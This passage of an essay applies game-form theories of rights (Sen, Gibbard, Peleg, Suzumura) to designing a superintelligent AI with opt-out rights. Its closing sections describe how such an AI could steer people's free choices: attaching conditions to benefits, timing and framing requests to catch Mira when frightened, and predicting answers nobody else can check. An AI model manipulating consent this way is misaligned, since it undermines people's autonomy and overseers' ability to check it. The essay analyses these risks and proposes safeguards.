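The economist Peter Bernholz seems to have taken a similar view in the same year, and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a formal version in 1981. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg 1998) describes a right in Gärdenfors's sense as a group's ability to restrict the social state to a certain set of states. Ana can restrict it to the states in which her walls are pink, but she can't pick one of those states, because that would also settle the color of Ben's walls. The economist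 Robert Sugden agreed that Sen had misdescribed liberty. *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (Sugden 1985) argued that Sen's defense of his theorem against this charge fails. According to Suzumura and his coauthors, Sugden was also the first to represent rights explicitly as game forms.

### What a game form contains

A game form has four parts:

- a set of players
- a set of strategies for each player
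- a set of possible outcomes
- an outcome function, which gives exactly one outcome for every combination of strategies, one from each player.

A strategy is a complete plan, so it can include instructions such as "go to the party if he invites me". A game form doesn't include preferences. If we add each player's ranking of the outcomes, we get a game, and we can ask what the players will do. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can reach an outcome she prefers by changing only her own strategy.

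A game form represents rights by limiting each person's strategies to the permitted ones. You have a right if you are free to use any of your permitted strategies and other people have to keep to theirs. If you invite a man to your party, he may come or stay at home, and nobody else may harass him for his decision. If you don't invite him, he isn't permitted to force you to invite him at gunpoint.

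Some rights, such as the right against arrest without a warrant, only limit what the state may do and don't give their holder any action to choose. In *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura point out that such rights don't depend on what the holder wants. They imagine a Hindu who wants to become a martyr by being executed for his religion. The government would still violate his right by executing him, and a definition that ties rights to the holder's preferences can't explain why.

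### Two people choosing shirts

Their main counterexample to Sen's definition involves two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. One, a conformist, wants them to wear the same color, and the other, a non-conformist, wants them to wear different colors.

| Rank | Conformist | Non-conformist |
|---|---|---|
| Best | both white | conformist blue, non-conformist white |
| Second | both blue | conformist white, non-conformist blue |
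| Third | conformist blue, non-conformist white | both white |
| Worst | conformist white, non-conformist blue | both blue |

Neither person knows the other's ranking or choice, and each picks the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad. The conformist wears blue because white could lead to her worst outcome, while blue can't lead to anything below her third. The non-conformist wears white because only blue could lead to his worst outcome.

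Suppose the conformist is decisive, in Sen's sense, between this outcome and "both white", which differs only in the color of her shirt. She prefers "both white", and it was available, so by Sen's definition the outcome violates her right. But she chose from her own wardrobe without interference, so she has no complaint about her liberty, though she may regret her choice.

Other rankings would produce the same kind of violation if Sen's condition instead protected her choice between the two states in which the non-conformist wears blue. The argument also doesn't depend on playing safe. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura claim that the example could be adjusted to give the same result for any other rule of choice under uncertainty.

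The trouble arises because a person who picks a shirt settles only one feature of the social state, while Sen's condition compares whole states. The two approaches agree if the non-conformist owns only a white shirt and the conformist knows it. She will then wear white, which leads to "both white". If she wrongly thinks he also owns a blue shirt, she may wear blue again to be safe. This would violate even a weaker form of Sen's condition that applies only when exactly two states are available.

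Gibbard's wider spheres would make her decisive over both pairs. Given her ranking, society would have to reject both states in which the shirts differ. This would give her the power to make the shirts match, which is more than people mean by a right to choose one's own shirt.

With game forms, the two people's rights can't contradict each other, because each has a free choice of shirt whatever the outcome. The cycle that Gibbard found among rights becomes a problem of predicting people's behavior, which may never settle. If one person wants only to match and the other only to differ, whoever dislikes the result would want to change shirts. Peleg proves that in this case no game form that gives each person exactly the power to choose a shirt has a Nash equilibrium, unless they may choose at random.

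### Lady Chatterley as a game

The shirt example is a good reason to reject Sen's definition of a right, but it doesn't remove his conflict. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura believe the conflict persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights. Suzumura later illustrated this with a version of the *Lady Chatterley* case in which Prude and Lewd each own a copy of the book. They rank the four outcomes as they did in separate universes, and the table shows these rankings as a game.

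| | Lewd reads | Lewd doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | Prude's 4th, Lewd's 1st | Prude's 2nd, Lewd's 2nd |
| Prude doesn't read | Prude's 3rd, Lewd's 3rd | Prude's 1st, Lewd's 4th |

Prude does better by not reading, whatever Lewd does. If Lewd reads, not reading gives Prude his third choice instead of his fourth, and if Lewd doesn't read, it gives Prude his first choice instead of his second. Likewise, Lewd does better by reading, whatever Prude does. So only Lewd reads, which is the third choice of both men, although both would get their second choice if only Prude read.

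This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a choice that is best for him whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither made it. The two men would act the same way even if they knew everything about each other. Nobody violates anybody's rights, and nobody has to produce a ranking with a cycle in it, but both men prefer another outcome to the one they get.

### When rights lead to inefficient equilibria

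An outcome is inefficient, in economists' terms, if everyone prefers another possible outcome. In *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) give conditions on a game form under which individual rights conflict with the Pareto principle, for several definitions of equilibrium. A person can veto a state if she has a strategy that prevents it whatever the others do. Peleg derives from one of their propositions that if two people can veto the same state, then for some profile of preferences the game has a Nash equilibrium with an inefficient outcome.

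For example, Ana and Ben can each veto "both pink" by painting their own walls white. Suppose both rank "both pink" first and "both white" second. If each expects the other to paint white, each does best to paint white too, because painting pink alone would produce a mismatch, which both like less than "both white". So "both white" is an equilibrium, though both prefer "both pink". The same argument works for any game form in which two people can each veto the same state. Suppose everyone ranks that state first and the outcome of both vetoes second. Then nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, because at least one veto would still block the first-ranked state.

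This guarantees a bad equilibrium at some profile, but the same profile may also have a good one. In the example, "both pink" is also an equilibrium, and an AI could bring it about only by telling each of Ana and Ben what the other would like. That wouldn't be enough for Prude and Lewd, who would each have to make his choice depend on the other's, as a contract allows. Adding such strategies to a game form can create a good equilibrium, but by Peleg's result it can't remove every bad one while two people can still veto the same state.

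A designer might keep Sen's definition of rights and promise less about unanimity. The AI would have to choose a state only if everyone ranked it first among those available. This promise is compatible with minimal liberalism. The designer might then hope to keep both promises by letting people act freely and accepting whatever equilibrium they reach. Peleg proves that this can't work, at least if the equilibria have to match the rule's choices exactly. His argument has three steps:

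1. Suppose the rule sometimes chose y although everyone preferred x. Then y would be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, so nobody could reach anything she liked better than y by changing strategy alone.
2. Now raise x to first place in everyone's ranking. Since x was already above y, this doesn't add to the states that anyone prefers to y, so y is still an equilibrium outcome.
3. But x is now everyone's first choice, so the rule must choose only x.

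This contradiction means the rule could never have chosen y. It would therefore satisfy the full Pareto principle after all, and Sen's theorem rules that out.

### Who decides what people may do

Somebody still has to decide which actions to permit. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, describe a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The railway could let the smoker smoke, in which case the non-smoker may leave, or it could require him to get her permission first. He would most like to smoke, preferably after she has left. She would most like clean air, but would rather leave than sit in the smoke. Under the first rule he smokes and she leaves, and under the second nobody smokes.

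Both passengers can take any of their permitted actions under either set of rules. Their disagreement about smoking has become one about the rules, and the railway has to weigh one passenger's wishes against the other's to settle it. Sen made this point in his 1992 reply to Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura: "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." He thought the connection with social choice becomes clear once we ask why society permits some strategies and forbids others.

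People might find it easier to agree on rules than on outcomes. Yudkowsky's guess that humanity's extrapolated volition would adopt a bill of rights depends on something like this. But even unanimous agreement on the rules doesn't prevent the conflict, as Suzumura shows with an example about religion. Under one set of rules, two men each choose their own religion and whether to read a book. Under the other, society picks one religion for both, and each man chooses only whether to read the book.

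The first man cares only about results. He most wants to be a Buddhist while the second man is a Christian, which is what happens if each chooses his own religion. The second man cares above all that people should be free to choose their religion. Both therefore prefer the freer rules. But their preferences about the book are like Lewd's and Prude's. Under the rules they both prefer, the Buddhist reads it and the Christian doesn't, although both would prefer that the Christian read it and the Buddhist didn't.

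In this framework, people rank combinations of rules and outcomes, because they may care about how an outcome comes about. In Suzumura's example, a father can divide a cake equally among three children or let them discuss how to divide it. The children might also agree on equal shares, but they would have had a say in the decision. Suzumura and Yoshihara identify conditions under which a democratic procedure can choose rules that are liberal, efficient and certain to have an equilibrium. But if the rules let two people veto the same state, Peleg's result still applies, and some preference profile will also have an inefficient equilibrium.

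Peleg avoids the question of who chooses the first rules by assuming that a society always has a constitution, which determines which changes are legal. This is reasonable for a country with a long legal history. A newly built superintelligence would have no such history. Its designers could start from existing law, but that law doesn't cover many of the things the superintelligence could do. The designers would have to decide, for instance, whether a person may copy her own mind. Yudkowsky objects that programmers who write a list of rights would be imposing their own morality, and this objection applies just as much to a list of permitted actions.

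### Liberty without control

Sen also objected to the idea that liberty is only a matter of control. A Hindu may have a right to be cremated according to Hindu rites, but he can't arrange it himself once he is dead. Similarly, a doctor who gives an unconscious patient the treatment she would have chosen serves her liberty, even though she controls nothing. Sen calls this indirect liberty. It depends on what the patient prefers and what happens to her, which a game form that lists only her own actions leaves out.

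Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura find Sen's argument convincing. They reply that the framework can allow someone else to choose on a person's behalf, provided he chooses as she would have. This seems right, but it is a large concession, because it makes the content of the right depend on preferences in cases like this. The doctor can't tell what he is permitted to do without knowing what his patient prefers.

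An AI that acted on people's behalf would often be in the doctor's position. People couldn't personally approve every decision about the air they breathe or the design of their medicines, so they would depend on the AI to choose what they would have chosen. An account of liberty that covered only what people control directly would overlook most of the AI's effects on them.

Sen thought that getting what you would have chosen isn't all that matters. If it were, a sufficiently accurate AI would never have to ask anyone anything. According to Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, Sen considered a man who would always choose vegetarian food if left to himself. If somebody gives him vegetarian food without offering him a choice, he gets the same meal, but the lack of choice seems to make a difference to his rights. Indirect liberty is therefore best understood as a substitute for a person's own choice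 when they can't act. A doctor may rely on his best guess about what a patient would want while she is unconscious, but he should ask her once she wakes up.

Indirect liberty also supports idealized preferences less than it seems to. The doctor has to work out what his patient would say if she woke up now. If she has always refused blood transfusions, he serves her liberty by not giving her one, even if he thinks a century of study would change her mind. If Mira fell unconscious tomorrow, an AI concerned with her liberty in this sense would follow her actual refusal of the memory treatment. The AI might still have a good reason to treat her, but that reason would be her welfare.

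### The opt-out as an action

If rights are permitted actions, an opt-out is an action that the person who has it can always take. The AI is another player, and what it may do depends on what that person has done. Once Mira refuses the treatment, the AI is no longer permitted to treat her.

Defining rights as permitted actions removes the contradiction in the mixed design, which required the AI to rank "treatment" both above and below "no treatment". With game forms, the AI only needs to rank "treatment" higher. It can agree with idealized Mira that the treatment would be better and still be forbidden to give it to her. For a designer who wants both CEV and a real power to refuse, this is the strongest argument for side constraints.

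In return, the AI must sometimes accept an outcome that everyone ranks below another. It has to let Mira's memory fail, and let Lewd read the book while Prude doesn't. It may suggest a bargain that would suit both men better, but it has to stop if either declines. It can still follow unanimous preferences about anything that people's own choices leave open. For example, if everyone wants the road, given the walls as they are, the AI can build it.

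The AI also shouldn't be able to punish people for opting out, for example by routing the new road past their houses. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura count a duty not to harass people for their choices as part of a right. They also note that many rights depend on circumstances, as when a country restricts criticism of the state during a war. An opt-out that lapsed in emergencies would be of little use if the AI decided what counted as an emergency. If people could use the right only by objecting, they would need to know what the AI was about to do.

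### Steering people through their options

An AI could respect all these limits and still have a great deal of control over what people choose. Nozick is free to live in Massachusetts or New York, but an AI that decides what each place is like can probably decide where he lives. It only needs to predict which state he would prefer under each arrangement and pick the arrangement that suits its purpose.

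One way to steer people is to attach conditions to things they need. *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2009) describes a mine owner who wants her workers to attend a particular church, and compares two systems of rights. In one, the employment contract has to specify whether the worker attends. In the other, he decides this for himself, employed or not.

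In both systems, the worker acting alone can guarantee that he is unemployed and goes to church, or that he is unemployed and doesn't. The owner acting alone can guarantee only that the worker is unemployed. Together they can bring about any combination of work and worship. So both systems have the same effectivity function, which is the list of what each person or group can guarantee. But the owner can make church attendance a condition of the job only in the first system. *Rights as alternative game forms* (Deb 2004) identifies a condition under which an effectivity function does capture everything relevant to rights, but McQuillin and Sugden's example suggests that a designer can't assume it always does.

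A superintelligence could offer people far more than a job in a mine. For example, it might offer a much longer life only to those who let it choose their religion. Everyone would be free to refuse, but perhaps hardly anyone would. A designer could forbid the AI to make help in one part of life conditional on obedience in another, as the second system does for the worker. That would prevent the crudest kind of steering, but some conditions are reasonable, such as a surgeon's requirement that a patient not eat before an operation.

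The AI could also steer people by controlling what they know about each other's choices. If it lets the conformist choose her shirt first and then shows the non-conformist what she is wearing, she expects him to pick the opposite color. She chooses blue to avoid her worst outcome and he wears white, which gives him his first choice and her her third. If he chooses first, he expects her to match him. He wears white because he dislikes "both blue" most, and she wears white too, so she gets her first choice and he gets his third. In both cases each person chose freely from their own wardrobe, but the AI determined who got their first choice by setting the order.

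Peleg's framework can detect this, because a person who chooses second can guarantee that the shirts match, or that they differ, and nobody can guarantee either when both choose at once. A designer could therefore require them to choose at the same time, but an AI that predicts people well can get around this requirement. If it tells the non-conformist in advance what the conformist will wear, he can react to her choice before she makes it. She could still surprise him, so he has formally gained no power, but in practice he nearly always gets what he wants.

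The AI could steer Mira even though her decision doesn't depend on anyone else's choice. Suppose it could raise the subject of the treatment in twenty different ways, for instance after a visit from her daughter or on a day when she has forgotten a friend's name, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting her to agree. If the AI tried all twenty, there would be about an 88% chance that she would agree at least once. This would look like pestering, and a rule could limit how often the AI may ask. But if the AI can predict which approach will work, it needs to ask only once, and it can do so without lying to her or taking away her freedom to refuse.

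If the AI picks the approach that leads to what idealized Mira wants, the result will usually be the one that the fully idealized design would have imposed, except that Mira will have agreed to it. Her agreement matters if she gave it because somebody finally explained the treatment in a way that made sense to her, but much less if she gave it because the AI approached her on a day when she was frightened.

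The AI has to ask Mira at some time and in some words, so it can't avoid the problem by asking neutrally. It could check whether her answer depends on how it asks. If she would say yes to one of twenty versions of the question and no to the rest, her yes mostly reflects which version the AI picked. A rule could let the AI act only on answers she would give to most fair versions. But somebody has to decide which versions are fair, and if only the AI can predict her answers, nobody else can easily check its work.

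A simpler safeguard is to let Mira decide in advance who will ask her about medical treatment, how often, and whom she can talk it over with. She would miss some explanations that might have helped her, but the AI could no longer choose when she is asked or who asks her. The AI might still predict whom she would pick and influence what that person believes about the treatment.
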